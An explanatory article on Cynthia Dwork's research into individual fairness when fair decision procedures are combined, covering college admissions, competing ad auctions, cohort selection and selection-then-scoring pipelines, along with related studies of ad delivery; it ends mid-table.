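# Cynthia Dwork on fairness under composition and in decision pipelines

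## Individual fairness, and how fair decisions can combine into an unfair one

The theory of algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that defines fair treatment mathematically and studies which procedures meet those definitions. Most of this work considers a single decision procedure that runs once, such as one bank scoring one pool of loan applicants. But a person's outcome often depends on several procedures. A student applies to several colleges and then needs money to attend one of them. A job advertisement reaches a reader only if no other advertiser wins the space on the page. Composition means combining such procedures, or several people's linked outcomes, into one system. Fairness under composition is the question of whether that system is fair when each of its parts is.

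Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard, took up this question in two papers with Christina Ilvento, the second also with Meena Jagadeesan, both of them at Harvard too. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2019) opened the subject. Its full version, with all the proofs, had gone online a year earlier (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018). *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) turned to processes that first select a group of people and later score its members. Both papers start from a definition of fairness that Dwork had developed some years before with four other computer scientists.

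### Treating similar people similarly

That definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Its principle is that a fair procedure treats similar people similarly, and a similarity metric makes the principle exact. The metric is a function D that gives, for one task, a distance from 0 to 1 between any two people, where 0 means that the procedure should treat them alike. A classifier is a procedure, possibly randomized, that assigns each person an outcome. For a yes/no decision, write p_u for the chance that person u gets a yes. The classifier satisfies individual fairness if, for every pair of people u and v,

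|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

Suppose two loan applicants are at distance 0.1. If the bank approves one of them with chance 0.6, it must approve the other with a chance between 0.5 and 0.7. This is why the definition needs randomness. A fixed cutoff gives chance 1 to the applicant just above the line and chance 0 to the applicant just below it, which is the largest possible difference between two people who may be nearly identical. (With more than two outcomes, the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, replaces the simple difference.)

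The metric limits how differently two people may be treated, but it doesn't determine who should do well. A lender seeking customers with good credit and one seeking customers with poor credit can both comply with the same metric of creditworthiness. A classifier that gives everybody the same chance always complies. Group fairness, by contrast, requires that demographic groups receive the same treatment on average, possibly after accounting for qualification, so it guarantees nothing to any individual member.

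Dwork, Hardt and colleagues showed that if a fair classifier produces an outcome and a later step uses only that outcome, the final result is also fair. For example, if a platform fairly labels programmers as having high, medium or low skill, and an employer sends invitations based only on those labels, the invitations are fair. But the final result can be unfair if the later step is a second classifier that also uses information about the people themselves.

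### One acceptance out of several

Dwork and Ilvento use college admissions as an example. Each student has a qualification between 0 and 1, and the distance between two students is the difference between their qualifications. Every college is fair in isolation, meaning that its admissions process is fair when run alone on all the students. But students arguably care most about whether at least one college accepts them. The same goes for someone looking for a mortgage or a job, although a second job offer can help in negotiating the salary.

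This way of combining decisions is called OR-composition, and the combined answer is yes if at least one college accepts. When the colleges decide independently, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 minus the product of the chances of rejection. The system is fair if, for every two applicants, these combined chances differ by no more than the distance D assigns to the pair.

Colleges that each treat applicants fairly may still produce an unfair result together, even when everyone applies to the same colleges. Suppose the distance between two students is 0.49, and each college admits the first with a chance of 0.5 and the second with a chance of 0.01. The gap between their chances equals the distance between them, so each college is within its limit. After two applications, the first student's chance of getting in somewhere is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the second student's is 1 − 0.99², or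 about 0.02. The gap has grown to about 0.73, which exceeds the limit.

For two identical classifiers the reason takes one line of algebra:

(1 − p_v)² − (1 − p_u)² = (p_u − p_v) × (2 − (p_u + p_v)).

The second application multiplies the original gap by 2 − (p_u + p_v), which is more than 1 whenever the two chances sum to less than 1. In the example the multiplier is 1.49. A wider gap is unfair only if it exceeds D, so colleges whose original gaps are well below D have some slack. But Dwork and Ilvento expect designers to use the full permitted distance for at least some pairs, to separate strong candidates from weak ones. They prove that for every metric with at least one distance strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set of fair classifiers whose OR is unfair, though the theorem doesn't establish how common such sets are.

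The same paper has some good news. If every applicant has at least an even chance of acceptance somewhere in an OR-fair system, then adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair. With two colleges, call the gaps between u and v at the first and second college t and t′. The combined gap is then

t × (chance that the second college rejects v) + t′ × (chance that the first college rejects u).

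Neither rejection chance is above one half and neither gap is above D, so the total cannot exceed D. The rule also applies to groups of selective colleges. An auditor can treat each group as one classifier if the group is itself fair and gives every applicant at least a one-half chance of acceptance. This condition is demanding because it covers even the weakest applicant. A student with a 0.01 chance at each college would need 69 applications to have an even chance of at least one acceptance.

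Gaps also close eventually, because with enough applications everyone with a real chance gets in somewhere. For two students with chances of 0.1 and 0.5, the permitted gap is 0.4. Their combined gap changes as follows (figures rounded).

| Applications | Chance of at least one acceptance, weaker student | Same, stronger student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
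| 3 | 0.271 | 0.875 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.969 | 0.559 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.996 | 0.427 |
| 9 | 0.613 | 0.998 | 0.385 |

The gap is too wide for anyone who submits between two and eight applications. Students apply to about that many colleges; Dwork and Ilvento assume five or ten. In lending, applying many times may also hurt applicants, since repeated credit inquiries can lower their credit scores. The problem affects online advertising much less, because the same person has many chances to see an advertisement, as long as nobody's chance is zero.

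Students apply to different numbers of colleges, contrary to the assumption so far. Some can afford more application fees, or have better counselling or more free time. If two equally qualified students each have a 0.3 chance of admission at every college, the one who applies to one college has a 0.3 chance of getting in, while the one who applies to five has about a 0.83 chance of getting into at least one. The metric puts the two students at distance 0, so their chances should be equal. Every college has treated them identically, and none can see the gap in its own records.

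### Admission and the money to attend

In AND-composition, the outcome is positive only if every classifier's decision is positive, and the classifiers usually serve different tasks. For example, a student who cannot pay for college gains little from being admitted without financial aid. The admissions office may compare students by academic merit and deliberately ignore their finances, while the financial aid office has a fixed sum to hand out and may compare them by need.

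In Dwork and Ilvento's example, a university admits ten students with the same academic qualifications. Two have family money or a private scholarship, five need aid for a quarter of the tuition, and three need aid for all of it. The aid office cannot fund everyone, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability p. This looks fair because the office treats all ten alike, but the two students with money can attend without aid, while the other eight can attend only with probability p. If p is 0.4, the two groups' chances of attending differ by 0.6, even though their qualifications are equal.

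Whether that is unfair depends on which metric is used to judge the final result. The ten students are at distance 0 by academic merit, which makes the gap a violation, but they are far apart by financial position. Dwork and Ilvento lean towards academic merit here, but they point out that the right metric for the whole system may belong to none of its parts. Buying a home, for example, takes a lender and a willing seller, and neither one's metric for comparing buyers is obviously the right one for judging who ends up with a house. Their theorem on AND-composition therefore allows the final metric to differ from both component metrics. Suppose both component metrics place some pair of people at a positive distance, and the metric for the final outcome places the pair no further apart than either of them does. Then there are classifiers, each fair under its own metric, whose combination is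 unfair.

This can happen even when the classifiers share a metric. Joining two identical classifiers by AND multiplies the gap between two people's chances by p_u + p_v, so chances of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.81 and 0.25, and the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.56. The arithmetic mirrors the OR case, because passing every test is the same as failing none. High chances therefore keep the gap from growing under OR but make it grow under AND. Real college entry is an OR of ANDs (admission and aid at one college, or at another), so a check that suits one layer of the system can be misleading for the next.

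### Comparison with differential privacy

Dwork is also one of the inventors of differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics from a database without exposing any one person in it. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record alters the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Much of the standard's usefulness comes from how it composes. If one analyst's query has a privacy loss of ε₁ and another's has a loss of ε₂, the total loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the analysts never coordinate. The keeper of the database can therefore set a privacy budget and subtract each query's loss from it.

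Dwork, Hardt and colleagues noted that differential privacy is a special case of individual fairness, in which databases take the place of people and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records on which they differ. Dwork and Ilvento argue that fairness doesn't compose as well as differential privacy does. A fairness gap can grow or shrink with each added decision, as the table shows. Each task also has its own metric, so a system may have to stay within several fairness budgets at once, and an increase in the gap that is tolerable under one metric may be disastrous under another.

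Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan draw the contrast less sharply in the second paper. They write that fairness degrades gracefully over repeated decisions for the same task, much as privacy does, but that unfairness can be arbitrarily bad when different tasks compete for the same person, or in pipelines where scores depend on who else was selected. The formula for two colleges supports their claim about repeated decisions. It gives each gap a weight of at most 1, so the combined gap is at most 2D, or nD for n colleges. This bound acts as a loose budget for a single task. With five colleges, it already gives no protection to a pair at distance 0.2, and it doesn't help when admission and aid follow different metrics.

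Part of the difficulty lies in measuring treatment by differences. Milan Mossé, a philosopher at Berkeley, returned to a variant that the 2011 paper had also proposed, in which ratios do the measuring. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, requires that

p_u ≤ p_v × e^d(u, v)

for every pair, where the distance d may now be larger than 1. His complaint about differences is that they become too easy to satisfy when chances are small. If a very selective university accepts nobody with a chance above 0.01, then any pattern of favouritism is fair for all pairs at distance 0.01 or more. It may give one student no chance and a similar student a chance of 0.01, and if many universities do the same, the second student will almost certainly get in somewhere and the first never will. A ratio rule forbids this at the first university, because no finite distance allows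 one person a zero chance and another a positive one.

Ratios also compose more neatly than differences. Under AND, the distances add up because the chances multiply, as in differential privacy. Under OR, the distance for the whole is at most the largest component distance. Any number of colleges that share one metric therefore form a fair system, provided that everyone applies to the same ones. The student with a 0.5 chance at each college is 50 times as likely as the student with a 0.01 chance to get into one college, and about 38 times as likely to get into at least one of two. The second application thus narrows the gap between them as measured by ratios, although it widens the gap as measured by differences.

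Both measures have limitations. Mossé's rule constrains only acceptances, so it treats acceptance chances of 0.99 and 0.999 as nearly the same, even though the first person is ten times as likely to be rejected. It also doesn't settle which metric should judge admission and aid together. It gives the sum of the two distances, but someone still has to decide whether that sum is an acceptable gap between equally able students.

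### Where the metric comes from

The main objection to this work is that it assumes a similarity metric nobody has. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues themselves called justifying access to a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Dwork and Ilvento call the missing metric the main practical barrier to individual fairness, but they assume a complete metric for every task so that they can study composition by itself. This is reasonable because their OR theorem covers every metric with an intermediate distance, so the warning applies whichever metric society might settle on. But checking whether a particular system is fair still requires someone to specify the distances.

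Asking people for the numbers can build their biases into the metric, as Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021). Human judgments of similarity are often systematically biased against the same marginalised groups, so surveying more people does not remove the bias. The metric also depends on earlier moral decisions. Fleisher compares two universities whose software learns from past admissions. At one, the software learns to prefer white applicants. The other has been adding points to black applicants' test scores, partly in response to bias in the test, and its software learns to admit more black applicants. Telling the unfair system from the fairer one requires deciding how race should count before building the metric. Fleisher therefore argues that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness, and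 adds that a college which rejects every applicant satisfies it perfectly. He concludes that the method is worth keeping as one among several. Dwork's framework can accommodate much of this criticism, since the 2011 paper already allowed for adjusted metrics and described its machinery as agnostic about whether a metric is correct, but bias in human judgments remains a problem for anyone who tries to build one.

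Several researchers have tried to get the similarity metric from human judgments. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, ask a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, and accept that a sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies on a fair-minded human arbiter and mostly asks easy questions about whether person a is more like b or c. She starts from the observation that an approximate metric is safe as long as it never overstates a distance. If D is the true distance and r is a reference person, the difference between D(r, x) and D(r, y) is never more than D(x, y), so it can be used in place of D(x, y). The easy questions rank everyone by closeness to r, and a few harder ones, which the arbiter answers with actual numbers, turn that ranking into approximate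 distances. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit bias. For implicit bias she suggests spot checks, in which other arbiters answer the same question with the sensitive details removed, though she says this is not a complete solution.

In *Abstracting Fairness* (2020), Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues require even less, only an expert who can accept or reject whole classifiers as fair. From those verdicts they extract a crude metric in which every distance is 0 or 1. Such a metric would eliminate the OR problem for students who apply to the same colleges, since people at distance 0 have identical chances at every college and individual fairness doesn't limit how differently people at distance 1 are treated. It would also discard the intermediate distances that make individual fairness more than sorting people into classes, though the paper describes how to build a finer metric by combining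 several experts with different tolerances. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgments about predictions of reoffending and tested several learning algorithms on them.

Olson, Deng and colleagues made the most recent attempt in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026). They still name the missing metric as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness out of wide use. Their method needs only the easy comparisons and tolerates mistakes in the answers. It assumes that experts err most often when b and c are almost equally close to a, and that the true metric is a weighted distance between people's recorded features. Under those assumptions, they prove that the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. In their experiments, a classifier that was fair under the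 estimated metric was about as fair under the true one. However, the model treats errors as random, so if all the experts share a bias, as Fleisher fears, the algorithm will recover the biased metric behind their answers.

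## When fair advertisers compete for the same person

When a web page has only one advertising space, the advertiser that wins it shuts out all the others. Dwork and Ilvento call this task-competitive composition, in which classifiers for different tasks compete for the same person and at most one can succeed. It also arises when two school activities take place at the same hour. College admissions are different, because several colleges can accept the same student.

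### One space and two advertisers

A fair system for a single space has to meet two conditions. It shows each person at most one ad, though it may leave the space empty. And for every task i and every two people u and v,

|chance that u sees ad i − chance that v sees ad i| ≤ D_i(u, v),

where D_i is the similarity metric for task i. Each task keeps its own limit, so people with equal job qualifications should see a jobs ad equally often, however different their shopping habits are. When two advertisers want the same person, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. The rule may be random and may vary from person to person. In an advertising auction it usually follows the bids, which need not match what the person would rather see.

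Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so the jobs metric puts them at distance 0, and the jobs advertiser bids on each of them with a chance of 0.8. A household-goods advertiser bids on Ana with a chance of 0.6 and on Ben with a chance of 0.1, which its own metric allows because Ana buys more for the home. Suppose the household-goods advertiser always wins ties. Ana and Ben then see the jobs ad only when that advertiser doesn't bid on them:

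Ana: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32

Ben: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72

The metric requires their chances to be equal, but they differ by 0.40. Settling ties with a coin toss raises the chances to 0.56 and 0.76, which halves the gap to 0.20.

Dwork and Ilvento's theorem covers any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, meaning that each metric places at least one pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. For any tie-breaking rule, there are two classifiers that are each fair in isolation but unfair when they compete under that rule. The proof constructs the classifiers for a given rule, so the same classifiers might be fair under a different rule. For example, if the jobs advertiser always won ties, Ana and Ben would each have a 0.8 chance of seeing its ad. Their chances of seeing the household-goods ad would be 0.12 for Ana and 0.02 for Ben, a difference well within that metric's limit.

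Some pairs of classifiers stay fair when combined. If a household-goods advertiser bid on everyone with the same chance, everyone's chance of seeing the jobs ad would fall by the same factor, and no gap would grow. Gaps can grow when a rival is more likely to bid on some people than others, and this can also affect people who differ in qualification. Suppose two candidates are at distance 0.1, and the jobs advertiser bids on them with chances of 0.5 and 0.4. If a rival that wins whenever both bid has a 0.1 chance of bidding on the stronger candidate and a 0.3 chance of bidding on the weaker one, their chances of seeing the jobs ad become 0.45 and 0.28, a gap of 0.17, which exceeds the distance between them.

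Dwork and Ilvento expect such failures to be common. Fixed priorities are a natural arrangement, but when one task always takes priority, any two people who are equally suited to the second task get different chances at it if their chances in the first differ. In their example, a school offers free breakfasts and a test-preparation class at the same hour. Hungry students will probably choose breakfast, however well they would have done in the class. They solve this with a bagged breakfast that students can take to class, which removes the conflict. Ties also tend to go to the task for which a person is best suited, and this often widens the gaps further.

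To see how large the violations might be, they simulated 100 students who could be invited to a seminar or a free pizza lunch, but not both. They drew each student's qualifications for the two events independently at random, and defined the distance between two students as the difference in their qualifications. For each event, they computed a fair classifier that favoured the best-qualified students, limiting the expected number of invitations to 30 for the seminar and 40 for the pizza lunch. They then combined the two classifiers under several tie-breaking rules and averaged the results over at least 100 random populations.

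| Who wins a tie | Event | Pairs of students over the limit | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar, always | Pizza | 23.0% | 0.061 | 0.35 |
| Pizza, always | Seminar | 19.8% | 0.069 | 0.39 |
| Coin toss | Pizza | 20.5% | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| Coin toss | Seminar | 14.0% | 0.034 | 0.19 |
| Pizza, with chance equal to pizza qualification | Pizza | 41.8% | 0.032 | 0.12 |
| Pizza, with chance equal to pizza qualification | Seminar | 21.0% | 0.067 | 0.41 |
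| Pizza, with chance equal to seminar qualification | Pizza | 25.0% | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| Pizza, with chance equal to seminar qualification | Seminar | 16.3% | 0.036 | 0.23 |

The last column averages the worst case from each population, and single cases exceeded 0.55. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that slightly loosening the definition of fairness would not solve the problem, because the worst violations are routinely above 0.2. The average is above 0.2 in five of the eight rows, though not for the coin toss. The simulation's design also makes violations somewhat more likely, because classifiers built to pick the best students use as much of the permitted distance as they can. The results show that violations occur easily under plausible rules, but the simulation can't measure how often they happen on a real platform.

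### Choosing the task before the person

Their remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition between tasks. The platform fixes a probability for each task, the same for everybody. When a person arrives, the platform draws one task at random using these probabilities and runs only that task's classifier. If the classifier accepts the person, they see the ad, and otherwise the space stays empty. If the platform draws the jobs task with probability q, a person whom the jobs classifier accepts with probability p sees the jobs ad with probability q × p. The difference between any two people's chances is therefore also multiplied by q, so a fair classifier stays fair.

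With equal odds, Ana and Ben each have a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of seeing the jobs ad. Their chances of seeing the household-goods ad fall to 0.30 and 0.05, respectively. The table compares this with the earlier rules.

| System | Jobs ad, Ana | Jobs ad, Ben | Any ad, Ana | Any ad, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household goods wins ties | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Coin toss decides ties | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
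| RandomizeThenClassify | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The platform can apply this remedy without knowing any metric and without the advertisers cooperating, but it has to leave some spaces empty that an advertiser wanted to fill. Filling them by running the second classifier whenever the first rejects someone would repeat the coin toss procedure, which had a gap of 0.20. In the pizza and seminar simulation, the remedy lost about half the value that the classifiers achieved when run alone. Raising every student's chance of an invitation by 10% reduced the loss to about 40%.

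A platform that earns money by filling ad spaces has little reason to accept such a loss. It could draw the better-paying task more often, but it would have to use the same odds for everybody. An auction, by contrast, makes money by giving each person's attention to the advertiser who values it most. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that practical adoption will probably need mechanisms that waste less. They also consider showing more ads to people in high demand, but this helps only until the page has no more room or the person has no more attention to give.

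Their analysis mostly assumes honest advertisers, but they warn that a dishonest one could exploit the competition through what they call "generalized steering". The name comes from the illegal practice of steering minority customers towards worse credit cards. Suppose an employer wants to hire more men than women for a technical role, and more women than men emphasise teamwork on their résumés. The employer heavily advertises a second job in teamwork management, with a single opening. Many women qualify for it, so they see that ad and never see the one for the better, technical job. RandomizeThenClassify would defeat the tactic, because the second ad would take the same share of everyone's ad spaces. The employer could still make the technical ad rarer, but it would become rarer for men and women alike.

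### Auctions that waste less

Other fairness remedies can also reduce what an auction earns. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, measure an auction by the total of the bids behind the ads it shows, as a share of the total if it always showed the highest bidder's ad. They show that requiring fairness separately for each kind of ad can cap this share at a very low level. Suppose there are nine kinds of ad with one advertiser each, nine specialists who each suit a different kind, and one all-rounder who suits all nine. Each advertiser bids 1 on its specialist and 1 on the all-rounder, and its metric treats the two as identical. The all-rounder has only one ad space, so their chances of seeing the nine ads add up to at most 1. Each specialist must have the same chance as the all-rounder of seeing the ad that suits them, so the specialists'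 chances also add up to at most 1. The platform therefore gets at most 2 out of a possible 10. With c kinds of ad, the cap is 2/(c + 1). The specialists miss ads they wanted, without any benefit to the all-rounder.

Their alternative is to let each person name the kinds of ad they care about. The platform then guarantees that they see those kinds at least as often as anyone else does. Ana and Ben would see job ads equally often if both named only jobs, but Ana might see fewer if she named household goods instead. When everyone names one kind, the best auction of this type can guarantee half of the maximum value. If the platform counts only the value of ads of the kinds people asked for, it loses none by showing the highest bid among them. However, people have no protection for the kinds they didn't name, including jobs they might have wanted had they known about them.

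Ads of the same kind also compete. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, point out that an ordinary auction turns tiny differences in bids into completely different outcomes. If one employer values Alice slightly more than Bob, and another values Bob slightly more than Alice, Alice may see only the first employer's ad and Bob only the second's, and one job may be much better than the other. The 2019 paper's solution was to show each ad with a chance proportional to its bid, or to a power of its bid. This prevents small differences in bids from causing large differences in outcomes, but it works badly when there are many low bidders. With one bid of 1 and a hundred bids of 0.1, making the chances directly proportional to the bids shows the top bidder's ad only one time in eleven, and the average value of the ad shown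 falls to 0.18.

The later design works in the opposite direction. It starts by giving every advertiser a chance of 1 of getting the space, then lowers these chances, more for low bidders than for high ones, until they add up to 1. A parameter sets how strongly the auction favours high bids. When it is set to 1, if every advertiser's bids on two people are within a factor λ of each other, the two people's chances of seeing any given ad differ by at most 1 − 1/λ². For bids within 5% of each other, the chances can differ by up to about 0.09. The auction achieves at least three quarters of the maximum value, however many advertisers take part. On auction data from Yahoo, it achieved more than 90% over a wide range of settings. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg, 2022) extends the approach to pages with several spaces.

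These losses are far smaller than the half lost in the pizza and seminar simulation, but the auctions solve an easier problem. Their guarantee applies only when each advertiser bids similar amounts on similar people, and the household-goods advertiser has good reason to value Ana and Ben differently. For competition between jobs and household goods, the authors still rely on people to name the ads they care about.

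### Job ads in the field

The best evidence that this kind of competition affects real job ads comes from Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*. Working with a small careers website, they ran a Facebook ad that read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries. The ad targeted men and women over 18, with the same maximum bid for both. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men received 45% more showings than women.

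The two economists tested several explanations. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131% of showings), so maximizing clicks would not explain showing it to fewer women. Women also use Facebook more than men. Measures of women's education, employment and legal equality in each country did not explain the gap. But Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women, against an overall average of 45 cents, and the premium was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. The higher price may reflect shopping behavior, since in data from a separate retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts. An advertiser bidding the same amount for everyone would therefore lose more auctions for women than for men.

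Lambrecht and Tucker call this explanation suggestive rather than conclusive, since they could not observe the auctions. The website paid almost exactly the same average price per click for men and women, which fits their account only if the website lost the more expensive auctions for women. Similar campaigns in the United States on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram also reached more men. The skew was largest on Instagram, where the ad was shown 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. Men also clicked more often there, so competition may not be the whole cause. When the researchers tried to correct the imbalance on Facebook by running separate campaigns for each sex, Facebook rejected the ad because its rules forbid excluding either sex from job ads.

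An earlier experiment, reported in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014), found a larger difference. The researchers created 1,000 simulated users, set half to female and half to male in Google's ad settings, and had them all visit the same employment websites. They then collected the ads that Google showed these users on the *Times of India* website. Two ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. When the researchers used the same set-up two months later, those ads appeared only 48 times, all to the male group, which was too few to establish a statistically significant difference. The researchers could not tell whether the cause lay with Google, the advertisers or some interaction between them. Either competition between advertisers or deliberate targeting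 could have produced the result.

### Facebook's changes to ad delivery

Facebook first responded to complaints about discrimination by restricting how advertisers could target people, but Chawla and Jagadeesan note that unequal delivery continued. Later audits found that Facebook's system delivered housing and job ads unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. Competition between advertisers is one possible cause, and another is the platform's prediction of which ads each person will find relevant.

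In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the complaint alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by housing law, such as race and sex. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which is meant to bring the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix eligible to see it. Meta introduced the system for housing ads in 2023 and later extended it voluntarily to employment and credit ads. It applies to ads that advertisers themselves identify as belonging to these categories (Ebadolahi 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

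The system works on the whole audience of an ad rather than on pairs of similar people, so it can balance men and women overall and still fail to reach mothers, whom household-goods advertisers may want most. Researchers who tested it with real ads found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reaches fewer people. The settlement allows Meta to reduce a disparity by showing an ad less often to the group that was seeing more of it. The settlement also measures disparities by the number of showings rather than the number of people reached. Lambrecht and Tucker found that women who saw their ad tended to see it more times than men did, so equal numbers of showings could still reach fewer women than men.

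When the Justice Department and Meta agreed on compliance targets, the department announced that court oversight would continue through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta has changed the system since. The settlement never required the system for employment or credit ads.

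## Choosing a group of people and then scoring its members

Unlike in the systems discussed so far, one person's outcome depends on other people's when an employer has a fixed number of places, because each acceptance leaves fewer for everyone else. The cohort selection problem, as Dwork and Ilvento call it, is to choose exactly n people from a larger population while respecting individual fairness.

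Suppose an employer has one place and considers two equally good candidates in turn, accepting each with probability 0.5. The first candidate has a 0.5 chance of getting the place, but the second has only a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance, because the employer considers the second only after rejecting the first. Their positions in the queue give them unequal chances even though the classifier treats them alike. Those positions are rarely random, since people with friends or relatives at a company often hear about its openings first. The place also stays empty a quarter of the time, whereas cohort selection must fill every place.

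### Two ways to fill the places

Dwork and Ilvento give two methods that turn a fair classifier into a fair way of choosing exactly n people. In one, PermuteThenClassify, the employer puts everyone in random order, runs the classifier on each person in turn, and stops after choosing n people. If the number of people left equals the number of places left, the employer chooses them all.

To prove that this is fair for any two people u and v, Dwork and Ilvento pair each order with the one in which u and v swap positions. u's chance of being chosen in one order differs from v's chance in the other by at most |p_u − p_v|. Since every order is equally likely, their overall chances also differ by at most this amount.

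The method works poorly when the classifier is too strict for the number of places. If there are 100 candidates for 20 places and the classifier accepts each with a probability of 0.05, the employer will typically accept about four people before everyone left must be accepted to fill the remaining places. Those 16 or so places go to whoever happened to be at the end of the list.

WeightedSampling lists every possible group of n people, gives each group a weight equal to the sum of its members' acceptance chances, and draws one group with probability proportional to its weight. The list can be very long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100. The acceptance chances across the population must add up to at least 1. Without this requirement, someone with a chance of 0.01 would be certain of a place if everyone else had a chance of zero, because every group with any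 weight would include that person.

Dwork and Ilvento expect WeightedSampling to choose better groups in general, but it doesn't always. Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2022), in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, give an example with two places and three candidates, whose acceptance chances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The best fair method always selects the strongest candidate, while WeightedSampling leaves that candidate out a quarter of the time and PermuteThenClassify one time in twelve. Their algorithm raises or lowers all the acceptance chances by the same amount, keeping each between 0 and 1, until they add up to the number of places. This gives the highest expected total score of any fair method. For candidates who arrive one at a time, they let the employer keep a limited number on hold until the end.

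### When no fair selection exists

Keeping candidates on hold avoids an impossibility result. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair method exists when an employer must answer each candidate immediately, an adversary controls the order of arrival, and nobody knows how many people will come. The employer has n places to fill, so if only n people come, it must accept them all. Because it can't tell whether more will come, it must always accept the first n. The next person then has no chance, however similar they are to the people already accepted.

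If the employer knows the size of the population, it can draw the winning positions at random before anyone arrives. This is fair, but it ignores the candidates' qualifications.

Quotas can also make fairness impossible. For example, a college might need half of its students to pay full tuition. It has 20 places, 10 applicants who can pay and 50 who cannot, and each applicant who can pay has five equally able counterparts among those who cannot. The college must admit all 10 who can pay. The other 50 compete for the remaining 10 places, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/5 or less, despite being at distance 0 from an applicant who is certain to get in.

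More generally, a quota rules out individual fairness if it forces the two groups' average chances of selection further apart than the average distance between matched members. The college could still run a fair selection separately within each group, but the gap between the groups would remain.

### Fair selection followed by fair scoring

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* adds a second stage. In its main example, a company hires a team and later promotes the best performer. A cohort pipeline first selects a cohort and then gives each member a score from 0 to 1, such as a share of a bonus or a chance of promotion. The score may depend on who else is in the cohort. Dwork and colleagues assume that each stage is fair in isolation, meaning that the selection step solves the cohort selection problem and that any two members of the same cohort get scores that differ by no more than the distance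 between those members.

These conditions don't limit how much a person's score can vary between cohorts. Suppose a company divides 100 people into ten teams of ten and hires one team at random. Members of the first team each get a score of 1 if hired, and members of any other team get 0. Everyone has the same 0.1 chance of selection, and teammates always get equal scores. But only members of the first team can get a promotion, even if members of other teams are equally qualified.

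The size of the gap depends on whether the comparison covers everyone or only the people selected. If not being hired counts as a score of 0, members of the first team average 0.1 and everyone else averages 0. Among people who are hired, the averages are 1 and 0. Two people at distance 0.1 would therefore pass a test that covers everyone but badly fail one that covers only those hired. If two people are equally likely to be selected, the test that covers everyone multiplies the gap in their later scores by that probability, so it is weakest when selection is rare.

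Dwork and colleagues imagine a job offer that states the chance of promotion after a year. Two similar candidates may be equally likely to receive an offer, yet their offers may state very different chances of promotion. When promotions or bonuses come long after hiring, they suggest comparing only the people who were hired. Comparing all candidates may be more suitable when interviews immediately follow résumé screening and only the final result matters.

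Average scores can also hide a difference in certainty. Suppose one candidate's offers always carry a 70% chance of promotion, while an equally qualified candidate's offers guarantee promotion 70% of the time and rule it out 30% of the time. The averages are equal, but only the second candidate can tell from an offer whether promotion will follow. To detect this difference, Dwork and colleagues define a "mass-moving distance". Two distributions of scores are within distance v if shifting each score by at most v/2 can bring the total variation distance between them down to v/2. The two candidates' offers are 0.6 apart on this measure. A score that is always 0.7 and one that varies slightly around 0.7 are close on this measure, though the total variation distance between them is 1.

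### The same talent on different teams

Reasonable pay rules can produce the same kind of unfairness. In an example by Dwork and colleagues, two teams of five have average qualifications of 0.6 and 0.4. Under the fixed-pool rule, each team divides 100 among its members, favouring the most qualified as far as fairness within the team allows. Under the equal-bonus rule, teammates all get the same amount, which depends on the team's average qualification. A third rule puts one person per team on a performance plan, on average, and favours choosing the least qualified. (The amounts are rounded.)

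| Team | Person | Qualification | Fixed-pool bonus | Equal team bonus | Chance of a performance plan |
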